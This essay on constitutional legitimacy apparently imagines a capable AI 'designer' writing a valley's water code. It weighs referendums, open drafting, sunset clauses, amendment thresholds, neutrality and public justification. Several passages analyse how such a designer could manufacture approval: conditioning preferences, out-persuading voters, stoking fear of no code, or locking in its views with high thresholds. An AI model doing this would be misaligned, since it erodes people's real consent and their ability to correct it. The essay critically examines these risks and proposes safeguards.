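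Rejecting a draft does more good when someone else helps write the next one. In the Seychelles in 1992, the ruling party held 15 of the 23 seats that the two main parties won on the constitutional commission, which met in private. Its draft would have allocated more than a third of the seats in parliament according to the presidential vote. The opposition campaigned against this, and more than 40% of voters said no, enough to block the draft. Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount (2008) report in *The Citizen as Founder* that the opposition then joined the commission, television showed its sessions live, and interest groups could submit proposals. The new draft dropped the link to the presidential vote, and over 70% of voters approved it.

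The opposition party mattered here as much as the vote did, because it told people what was wrong with the draft. Elkins and colleagues also warn that voters who know how hard it was to reach any agreement may accept a poor draft to avoid starting again.

Voters can say more if they vote on each clause. When Massachusetts tried again in 1780, its convention asked town meetings to go through the draft constitution article by article and send back objections. But the convention then had to add up hundreds of conditional answers, and the historian Samuel Eliot Morison concluded that it had counted them rather generously in its own favour.

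### Participation before the vote

If a final vote comes too late, perhaps the public should take part in the drafting. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, tested this idea on 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They graded each stage of the process (drafting, debate and ratification) as imposed from above, mixed, or open to the public, then compared how democratic the countries were afterwards.

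*Can Constitutions Improve Democracy?* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) concludes that a referendum can rarely make up for a closed drafting process. Only openness in drafting made a statistically significant difference to democracy. Moving from closed to open drafting was associated with a rise of about 2.2 points over the next three years, on a scale from −10 to 10. Democracy improved in 82% of the cases with open drafting, but in only 45% of those that brought the public in later.

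The finding rests on 17 constitutions with open drafting. If three of the successes had failed, the 82% would have been about 65%. Even if drafting had a significant effect and ratification didn't, the two effects may not be reliably different from each other. Countries may also write constitutions more openly because they are already on their way to democracy. To deal with this, the researchers used general strikes as a source of outside variation, assuming that strikes affect later democracy only by opening up the constitution-making process. That assumption is hard to believe, because a general strike can also bring down a government.

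In *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) argue that new constitutions strengthen liberal democracy more when rival elites agree on them. They reason that when no party can pass a constitution alone, each insists on protection against the others, and the opposition later has the motive and the means to enforce it. Their 2018 draft covers 131 constitutions and compares the ten years before each constitution-making process with the ten years after. On a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1, countries whose drafting body needed at least two independent parties to agree rose from 0.23 to 0.50, while the others rose from 0.21 to 0.32. With further controls, the extra gain was about 0.08 to 0.11, and it was clearly detectable for only the first four to six years. Neither public consultation nor referendums had a consistent effect.

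The two teams disagree partly because they count different things as participation. Eisenstadt and colleagues could grade drafting as open if voters had freely elected a special assembly to do it. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer count that as representation by elites. They name Sweden in 1974 and Finland in 2000 as countries where elected drafters worked without direct public involvement. Eisenstadt and colleagues list Venezuela's 1999 constitution among those made without society's participation, while Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer record public consultation before and after the first draft, under the control of one political force. The samples also differ, because Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer left out constitutions that operated mainly under dictatorships.

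Both papers find that it matters who takes part when drafting starts, and neither finds that a referendum makes a country more democratic. Elkins and colleagues are a little more hopeful about referendums. Their abstract reports limited support for benefits to legitimacy, peace and endurance, but the data they analyse cover only what constitutions contain. In a sample of 413 constitutions, those that went to a referendum made an average of 2.26 of six offices elective, compared with 1.8 for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that countries with democratic habits may choose both referendums and elections. A referendum could also add elections on paper without changing how anyone governs.

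Tunisia has since become a warning for both sides. Eisenstadt and colleagues praised the open process that produced its 2014 constitution. In 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and the next year he put his own constitution to a referendum. About 95% of voters approved it, on a turnout of roughly 30%.

Consultation can serve the people who organise it. Martin (2025), in *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*, counted public consultation in 121 of 300 constitution-making processes between 1974 and 2021, and argues that elites use it to build support for their own projects. More than 400,000 people took part in debates on Eritrea's draft constitution in the 1990s, before the country became one of the world's most repressive dictatorships.

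None of these studies measures whose values ended up in the rules. Eisenstadt and colleagues concede that early public input may not matter much for a constitution's content. An open process might therefore produce a healthier democracy but still leave most of the designer's preferences in the text.

### Laws that shape their judges

So far the voters have had opinions of their own, which the designer had to work around. Given enough time, a designer could change those opinions instead. The British writer C. S. Lewis described an extreme case in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation of "Conditioners" with the scientific skill and political power to make later generations want whatever the Conditioners chose. Lewis thought this would be the power of a few people over everyone born after them, though people would call it humanity's power over nature. The later generations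 would not feel oppressed, because their desires would suit their laws.

Lewis also argued that the Conditioners would reject all inherited morality as the product of earlier conditioning, and so would have only their impulses to guide them. This step is less convincing, because the designer that loves rivers could teach children to love them out of conviction. However noble its reasons, the children would still live under its conception of the good.

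Laws can affect what people want even if nobody has such powers. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles reviewed evidence that markets and other institutions change people's tastes and values by affecting how people interpret situations, which norms spread, and how parents raise children. His evidence included surveys by the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues, who found that people with more freedom to direct their own work also valued self-direction more in their children. Some independent-minded people presumably choose such jobs, so the work may explain only part of the difference.

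Living under a code can change what people want, which creates a problem for any later vote on it. Suppose a code that leaves 8 points of water in the river stays in force for twenty years. Children grow up swimming and fishing there, and the median voter's ideal moves from 4 points to 7. Under a code that left 1 point, the banks would fill with orchards and packing sheds, and the median might move to 2. Each code would then win a vote against the other in the valley where it had been in force. The residents would be voting sincerely in both valleys, but we couldn't tell from their approval which code was better.

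In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster studied the tendency that Amartya Sen noticed in people who have long been deprived. Elster called it adaptive preference formation and argued that people don't notice it happening to them. He also warned against assuming that rulers cause all the resignation they benefit from, since people can resign themselves to their situation to avoid frustration. So the townspeople who ask for little water may never have heard any propaganda.

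### Informed and produced approval

All education shapes people, so the mere fact that a law influenced someone's opinion can't discredit it. Philosophers have looked for something more specific.

Elster's account suggests giving people the missing option and seeing whether they still reject it. If townspeople who prefer rationing change their minds as soon as water becomes plentiful, they were probably resigned to it. If people have lived under both arrangements and keep the same preference when they move back, their preference more likely reflects something they learned. The council could try this by letting one district use a different code for several years, but it would learn little if the residents had already spent their whole lives under the first code.

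In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams proposed testing a justification for power by asking whether people would still accept it if they understood how they had come to accept it. Approval shouldn't count if it was produced by the power it supports. Suppose residents learn that the designer removed every dry-year harvest figure from the school textbooks. If they then lose faith in the code, their earlier approval was worth little. The test is hard for residents to apply because the designer may know much better than they do how their beliefs arose.

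In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman asked whether a person resisted the process by which a desire developed, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it at the time. This test distinguishes a swimming lesson from a hidden campaign fairly well in adults, but a small child can't yet judge what she is being taught.

Lewis wrote that older teachers treated pupils as grown birds treat young ones when they teach them to fly, while the new kind treated them as a poultry-keeper treats young birds. The grown birds fly too, so they pass on something they live by. But a designer that sincerely loves the river is also passing on what it lives by, and it could meet Lewis's standard without ever mentioning the farmers' side.

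The political scientist Devra Moehler found that people who took part in making Uganda's 1995 constitution learned more about democracy but trusted their institutions less. This result is encouraging because a process that only manufactured approval should have made them more trusting.

These tests matter more if legitimacy depends on what people believe. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as the widespread belief among those subject to power that its use is rightful, and argues that an AI system can govern well without it. This is a good warning, since a code that works doesn't prove that anyone authorised it. But on this definition, a designer skilled enough to get most people to believe its use of power is rightful would thereby make it legitimate. Abiri's proposals include impartial review and a right to challenge decisions, which at least give people a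 way to raise doubts.

A very capable designer might pass every test here. It could explain its methods openly to people it had already taught to admire them.

### Persuading the voters

A referendum campaign gives the designer much less time, but the designer may not need long. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the stronger evidence, because people can agree with an argument just to be polite, but donating costs them money.

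Donating is a smaller decision than accepting a constitution, and voters in a referendum usually also hear from opponents, friends and newspapers. The experiments therefore don't show how many votes such a system would change, but they are evidence against the assumption that voters can resist a capable advocate because they already resist capable people.

In the setter model with a status quo of 0, the median voter will accept any law up to twice her ideal, so each point by which the designer raises her ideal lets it raise the law by two. If it persuades her to want 5 instead of 4, the most she will accept rises from 8 to 10, the designer's own ideal. The designer could also get more without changing her ideal, by exaggerating how bad life would be without a code.

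Persuasion isn't always manipulation, and a good draft deserves a good advocate. The council could give the opponents an equally able advocate and publish both cases early enough for residents to compare them. The designer shouldn't choose the opponents' advocate, and the arrangement would help only if that advocate really tried to win.

### Laws that expire

If people can't be sure their consent was informed, they may want a chance to withdraw it. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it but may not bind those who come later. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

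Jefferson argued that a power of repeal was not equivalent to automatic expiry, because repeal requires someone to assemble a majority despite factions, bribery and unequal representation, while an expiring law ends unless somebody renews it. Madison replied that regular expiry would cause a dangerous struggle each time and reduce the value of property that depended on the laws. He added that the living benefited from improvements the dead had made, and so owed them something in return.

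Actual constitutions have typically lasted about as long as Jefferson proposed, though not by design. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that about half of those written since 1789 were gone within 19 years. But when a constitution ends in a coup or a collapse, the living have no more say than they would under a permanent one. They also found that constitutions tended to last longer when they were easier to amend, presumably because people could repair them without starting again.

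Legislatures use Jefferson's idea on a smaller scale in sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a certain date. These clauses don't always lead to much reconsideration. The US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. New York's constitution requires a vote every twenty years on whether to call a convention to revise it. In 2017 about 83% of voters voted no. They may have liked their constitution or feared what a convention would do to it.

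Letting rules expire can even strengthen their designer. If the water code lapses and the valley falls back to 0, whoever drafts the renewal can again demand nearly 8. If the code stays in force at 8 and anyone may propose a change, a resident who shares the median voter's views can propose 4 and win. Who can propose revisions may therefore matter more than when they fall due. Swiss citizens have this power and can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment with 100,000 signatures. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions approved by referendum were no more likely than others to let citizens propose laws.

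Choosing the date is also difficult. A one-year trial of the water code may not include a drought. A twenty-year trial probably will, but by then many of the people judging the code will have grown up under it. And if the river dries up in the meantime, voters can later restore the water, but they can't bring back a fish species that has died out.

### How hard change should be

A designer that can't stop people revising its code may still be able to choose how many of them must agree. The table uses the same nine residents, with ideals from 0 to 8, and a code that leaves 7.9 points in the river. It shows how far a single amendment could reduce that amount.

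| Votes needed to amend | Lowest amount that could pass |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | Just above 0.1 |
| 6 of 9 | Just above 2.1 |
| 7 of 9 | Just above 4.1 |
| 8 of 9 | Just above 6.1 |
| 9 of 9 | No reduction possible |

If five votes were enough to change the rules, the designer's opponents could take back almost everything, but if eight were needed, most of the designer's preference would survive, even though the residents had a fair procedure for changing it. The designer needn't argue about rivers to get this result. It can recommend a high threshold for the good reason that farmers and builders need stable rules.

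A high threshold for changing rules favours the existing ones, so choosing one is a value judgement. The right threshold depends on what the rule protects, not only on how much flexibility a society needs. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress prohibit the import of enslaved people. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that touch its guarantee of human dignity. Although both clauses restrict later majorities, most people now approve of the German one and condemn the American one because of their views on dignity and slavery.

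## Rules that people with different values can accept

People disagree about which rules deserve protection from later majorities, and some philosophers doubt that any procedure will end such disagreements. These philosophers expect reasonable people to keep holding different values, so they would limit the designer to rules that people can accept without agreeing on how to live.

### Berlin's value pluralism

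Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, gave a well-known reason to expect lasting disagreement. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that there are many genuine goods, that they often conflict, and that there is no common measure for deciding how much of one to give up for another. This view, called value pluralism, doesn't reduce values to matters of taste. On Berlin's account, a valley that drains its river for a larger harvest loses something good, and so does a valley that goes hungry to keep its fish. If he was right, there may be no correct way to share a river for even a perfectly wise designer to find.

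Berlin thought that pluralism gave people a reason to value liberty. If good things conflict, everybody has to choose among them, and often nobody can show that one choice is right for all. The American political theorist William Galston later developed this into an argument for wide guarantees of individual freedom. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects that argument. One difficulty is that liberty is itself one of the competing goods, so if those goods have no ranking, liberty does not rank above piety or solidarity. A designer could agree with Berlin about pluralism and still write a code that gives up free choice for a closer community.

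*A Liberal Pluralism* (2013) also criticises Galston and George Crowder, and looks for Berlin's own view in his essay on John Stuart Mill, which credits Mill with the belief that human beings are most themselves when they choose for themselves. Adding this belief to pluralism does produce a strong case for liberal rules, but the case then rests mostly on the belief, which a monk who has vowed obedience can reject. Riley (2005), in *Interpreting Berlin's Liberalism*, reads Berlin as a sophisticated liberal rationalist whose pluralism doesn't undermine his liberalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds many ambiguities in how Berlin stated his pluralism, which may be why his readers still disagree. Whatever Berlin meant, a designer that believes in pluralism needs some further value to decide which rules to write.

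### One law and four reasons for it

For many liberals, that further value is neutrality. Suppose the valley's council is considering a law that closes every shop on Sunday. The law's wording is the same in every row of the table, but the council's reason for it determines whether Patten would call the law neutral in its aim (what it is meant to promote) and its justification (why that is worth promoting).

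| Why the council wants Sunday closing | Neutral aim? | Neutral justification? |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity is true, so the law should bring people to church | No | No |
| Churchgoers commit fewer crimes, so the law should bring people to church | No | Yes |
| Christianity is true, and it teaches that workers deserve a rest | Yes | No |
| Workers need a day off at the same time as their families | Yes | Yes |

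A Sunday closing law has the same effects whatever the reason for it. A shopkeeper who rests on Sunday anyway can still open six days a week, but a competitor whose religion forbids work on Saturday can open only five, about 17% fewer. So even the law in the last row fails the test of effects.

In *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Pennsylvania law that banned the Sunday sale of clothing, furniture and many other goods. Orthodox Jewish merchants in Philadelphia, who had to close from nightfall on Friday to nightfall on Saturday, complained that they would lose a large part of their trade under the law. One of them, Braunfeld, said he would lose his business. In a related case from Maryland, the Court had accepted that a Sunday law with religious origins now provided a day of rest and recreation.

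Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four justices, upheld the Pennsylvania law. He accepted that it made the merchants' religion more expensive to practise, but said it didn't make the practice illegal. He argued that in a country with almost three hundred denominations, legislators could not avoid every law that happened to cost some believers more than others. But such a law would be invalid, he wrote, if the state could achieve its purpose without the burden.

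The merchants suggested doing that by exempting anyone who rested on another day. Warren thought this might well be the wiser policy, but he didn't think the Constitution required it. Open shops would disturb the quiet, and their owners would have Sunday customers almost to themselves. Other shopkeepers might then claim religious objections to working on their least profitable day, and officials would have to investigate whether they were sincere. Justice William Brennan dissented on the question of religious freedom. He thought the court should start from the people whose liberty the law reduced, not from the state's collective goals.

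Canadian judges reached opposite results on two similar laws because the laws had different purposes. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Sunday Shopping*, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the federal Lord's Day Act in 1985 because its purpose was to make people observe the Christian sabbath. The next year, it upheld an Ontario law that closed shops on Sundays to give retail workers a common holiday. The judges recognised that this law also burdened people who rested on Saturday, but they gave great weight to its exemption for shops that closed that day.

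A council that tests only a law's purpose can therefore stop a designer that admits it wants to promote its religion. A more careful designer could get the same clause approved by saying that it gives tired shop workers time to rest.

### Equal treatment without equal results

Patten's alternative, neutrality of treatment, requires the law itself to help or hinder each way of life equally. He compares this to a philanthropist who gives two worthy projects the same amount of money, rather than whatever each needs to be as successful as the other. With equal gifts, one project may do much better than the other.

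A council could apply this to days of rest in several ways. It could leave opening hours to shops and their workers, an example of what Patten calls privatization. It could guarantee every worker a weekly day off and let them choose the day. This fits his strategy of generic entanglement, where the state supplies something that people with almost any way of life can use. Under his third strategy, evenhandedness, the council would protect different religions' days of rest to a comparable degree. None of these guarantees a day when the whole town is quiet, which is what some supporters of Sunday closing want most.

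The idea also bears on religious exemptions. In *Le principe de neutralité comme justification des exemptions religieuses*, Leyva (2021) describes a dispute between people who think a neutral state should give religious groups no special recognition and multiculturalists who think public institutions already favour some groups. Leyva examines Patten's principle as an alternative. If the council has already made Sunday the official day of rest, an exemption for people who observe Saturday as their day of rest looks more like a way to restore equal treatment than a privilege.

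A river is harder to treat neutrally than opening hours. The council could give every resident an equal share of the 100 units to use, sell or leave in the river, and forbid anyone to pump out what others have left. If a tenth of the residents leave their whole share, 10 units stay in the river. But if the fish need 20 to survive, the river lovers lose them despite being treated the same as everyone else. Patten accepts results of this kind. In his example, a town opens a field to any team sport, and the softball players get their games, but there are too few cricketers for a match. The designer also has to decide who gets equal shares, since giving them to farms instead of residents would change how much water stays in the river.

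### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how people with deeply different religions and philosophies could share a constitution. He proposed that they agree on a limited set of political principles, which each supports for reasons drawn from her own beliefs. For example, a Catholic might accept freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and a follower of Mill might accept it because she thinks people learn by trying different ways to live. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

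John Rawls wanted an overlapping consensus to be firmer than a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century sometimes tolerated each other because neither could win, but both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion, so toleration was likely to end once one side grew strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, a group that gained power would keep the shared principles because it believed in them.

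Rawls also expected citizens and officials to defend the most basic laws with reasons that others could reasonably accept, and not only with their own religion or philosophy. He applied this requirement, a form of public justification, to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and most of a water code concerns neither. A designer could therefore meet the requirement and still settle many of the code's clauses by its own conception of the good.

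The American philosopher Gerald Gaus developed a version that covers more laws but doesn't require shared reasons. Billingham explains in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* that, on this view, a coercive law is legitimate only if every reasonable person has sufficient reason, by her own standards, to accept it. She must have reason to prefer it to having no law on the subject, even if she thinks another law would be better. The laws that meet this condition for her are her eligible set, and a democratic vote chooses among the laws that meet it for everyone, called the socially eligible set.

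Suppose the farmers would ideally leave 18 units in the river, the townspeople 22 and the river lovers 30. Each group would rather have no code than one that misses its ideal by more than 15 units. The table shows which drafts each group would accept.

| Units left in the river | Farmers | Townspeople | River lovers | Acceptable to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
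| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | No | No | Yes | No |

The groups can accept 20 units for different reasons. The river lovers care about the fish, the townspeople want the current to dilute their sewage, and the farmers may just want to avoid a fight.

The set of drafts acceptable to everyone shrinks as the groups' views diverge. If the farmers' ideal falls to 10 units, they reject the draft that leaves 30, and only the draft that leaves 20 remains. If the river lovers' ideal then rises to 40, they reject that draft, and no draft is acceptable to everyone. A fourth group could only rule out drafts that the other three accept.

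If the set of acceptable drafts is empty, the valley has no code, and whoever has the biggest pumps takes the water. If people feared this enough to accept anything within 25 units of their ideals, the drafts that leave 20 and 30 would both become acceptable again, even with the more extreme views. So a designer that can make people afraid of having no code can give itself more drafts to choose from, much as in the setter model.

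Gaus also asked what people would have reason to accept after a respectable amount of good reasoning with easily available information, rather than what they accept now, because otherwise someone could block a law through an obvious mistake. Billingham imagines a law that makes drivers pay for equipment to clean their exhaust. Becky believes everyone has sufficient reason to accept it, because anyone who reasoned well would see that the equipment works. Colin thinks the evidence is disputed and that some people could reason well and still reject the law. Becky and Colin therefore disagree about whether the law is legitimate, even though they share a theory of legitimacy.

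In the valley, this question leaves a lot to an able designer's judgment. The designer might find a calculation about groundwater easy and sincerely conclude that any farmer who reasoned properly would accept its draft.

### Many communities and a right to leave

If people can agree on very few rules, they may do better in separate communities. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick listed several dozen people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, to support his view that no single kind of society could be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people are free to form communities and to leave them. A community may be communist or strictly religious, as long as it doesn't force anyone to join or stay.

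Nozick contrasted design devices with filter devices. Someone using a design device works out what the best society would be like and then builds it. A filter device starts with many candidates and removes the ones that fail, as when people try living in different communities, abandon some, and copy or improve others. Nozick thought filtering suited designers who know too little to describe the end result in advance. It also keeps any one designer from deciding everything according to their own ideal.

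The filter still applies a standard, though, because it keeps the communities that people stay in, which may not be the ones that are good to live in.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas compared a free society to a group of islands, each a separate community, in a sea of mutual toleration. He thought freedom of conscience mattered most, so people must be free to leave a community they cannot accept. But he argued that no central authority should make all communities meet a common standard of justice. He knew that some would treat their members badly, but he thought it more dangerous to give one authority the power to correct them all.

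Both proposals are weakest for children, who didn't choose their community and can't easily leave. Nozick admitted that children would need to learn about other communities and that their own community might want to prevent this. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, because high school threatened the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should hear from the children, since a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. If the council leaves such decisions to parents, some children will grow up without the knowledge they need to leave, but if it makes every school teach about other ways of life, it favours individual choice over tradition.

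Adults may also have a right to leave that they can't afford to use. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite farming colony in Manitoba had expelled members who joined another church. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the former members had no claim to a share of the colony's property, which was held in common. Kukathas argued that the cost of leaving may affect someone's decision but not her freedom to make it. Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, pointed out in 2002 that girls in many traditional communities have strong reasons to leave but are the least able to, because they often get less schooling and marry young.

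Suppose a woman would rate her life elsewhere at 80, but the hardship of leaving would take 30 off that. She will stay as long as she rates her life at home above 50. Without that hardship, her community would have to offer her a life she rates at 80 or more to keep her. A designer can therefore write harsh rules, make leaving hard, and truthfully report that almost nobody leaves.

Someone also has to protect people who want to leave. Nozick gave this job to a minimal state, which would have to decide whether a debt can keep someone from leaving, how old a child must be to leave alone, and whether a member who leaves can take any property. Its decisions would make some communities easier to sustain than others. Kukathas wanted less central power, but this makes it less clear who would force a community to let someone leave.

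Letting separate communities choose their own codes can't settle a dispute over a river they share. If the upstream community takes most of the water, the downstream one can't restore it by choosing a different code. They would still need a common rule that both could accept.

### Laws that promote good lives

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz rejected neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He valued personal autonomy, meaning that people shape their own lives, but thought it valuable only when they pursue something good. Autonomy also requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, which individuals often can't create alone. Raz concluded that governments should help to maintain such options and may discourage worthless ones, mostly with taxes and subsidies instead of force. A common day of rest seems to fit his argument, because a worker can't create one just by taking the day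 off herself.

Patten replies that modern liberal societies already offer thousands of options. Raz later wrote something similar, adding that many societies keep the poor, foreigners and other groups from reaching enough of them. Patten points out that a neutral state can fix this with redistribution and laws against discrimination. His reply is less convincing for the river, because the thousands of other things residents could do don't replace swimming in it, and only a common rule can keep it flowing.

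In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher argued that governments have as much right as private individuals to promote the good. One objection is that doing so burdens people who disagree about what is good. Patten considers a reply, close to one of Sher's, that the burden ends if the policy succeeds, because people who take up the better way of life then enjoy its benefits.

Patten doubts that everyone would take up opera. Suppose a council taxes 100 people $10 each to subsidise it, and 60 of them come to love it. The other 40 pay for something they don't want, and if they prefer musicals, the theatre that stages them may lose part of its audience to the opera and raise its prices. He calls this unfair because it reduces their opportunity to follow the conception of the good they actually hold. He accepts that a small subsidy might be justified if it saved opera from disappearing, because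 the unfairness would be slight.

This objection applies only if the policy fails with some people. Patten thinks it would take "a small miracle" for such a policy to succeed with everybody, but a designer with the skills of C. S. Lewis's Conditioners might manage it. Nobody would then be left to bear the burden, and a critic would have to object to how the designer had changed people's minds. Neutralists also worry that governments judge the good badly, but this worry would be weaker for a wiser designer. In these respects, neutrality is harder to defend when the designer is more capable, although such a designer is also more dangerous if it ignores neutrality.

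### Whether the test passes itself

Someone who believes that the whole valley must keep the sabbath may say that all these theories impose their own value, that people should be able to live in different ways. She has a point, because a designer that lets everyone choose a day of rest has rejected her view of a good valley. But she can still keep her sabbath under its rules, while her neighbours couldn't keep their own days of rest under hers. Most people will think this difference matters a lot. She may not, since she doesn't judge a society by how many people can live as they choose.

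Patten never claimed that his starting point was neutral. He thinks the state has no reason to be neutral towards conceptions of the good that deny other people a fair opportunity to follow their own. Someone who demanded equal treatment for such a conception would be asking the state to respect her opportunity by helping her take away other people's.

Theories of public justification are more exposed to this objection, because they require power to be justifiable to every reasonable person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* notes that Steven Wall called the idea self-defeating in 2002, and *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason* lists Raz, Allen Buchanan and David Enoch as other critics who have made the charge. They argue that the principle allows political power only on grounds that all reasonable people can accept. But many apparently reasonable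 people reject the principle itself, so by its own test it can't be a ground for using power.

David Estlund, an American philosopher, replied by limiting whose acceptance counts. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he made acceptance of the principle one of the conditions for having a say, so people who reject it can't veto it. With that requirement alone, any sect could pass its own test by counting only its members, so Estlund held that the principle must also be true. His position is consistent, but a designer that adopts it has to claim to know an important moral truth that many of the people it governs deny.

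Gaus answered that the principle doesn't apply to itself, because it tests coercive laws and isn't one. In the same way, a council rule that every dam needs a permit doesn't itself need a permit.

According to Billingham, Wall replied in 2013 that this misses the reason for having the principle. Gaus thought it authoritarian to force one person's view of morality on someone who reasonably rejects it. But if the council enacts the exhaust law over Colin's objection, Colin has to live under Becky's view of what counts as justified to him. The council could avoid this by enacting only laws that pass every reasonable person's version of the test. Wall thought hardly any laws would pass, which would leave the valley close to anarchy.

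Billingham thinks Wall was wrong to describe this as a problem about whether the principle applies to itself, but agrees that Gaus's supporters need an answer. He answers that the council may enact the exhaust law. Gaus's theory is meant to respect people's values, not their opinions about which laws are legitimate, and Becky believes that Colin's own values give him sufficient reason to accept this law. Billingham accepts that Gaus's supporters must then claim that their account of public justification is correct.

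His answer is less reassuring if Becky is the designer and much cleverer than Colin. She can tell him what his own values commit him to, and he may not be able to spot a mistake in her argument. The council could let Colin decide for himself what his values require, but it would then lose some good laws because he had misunderstood his values. Gaus asked what people would accept after better reasoning in order to prevent that.
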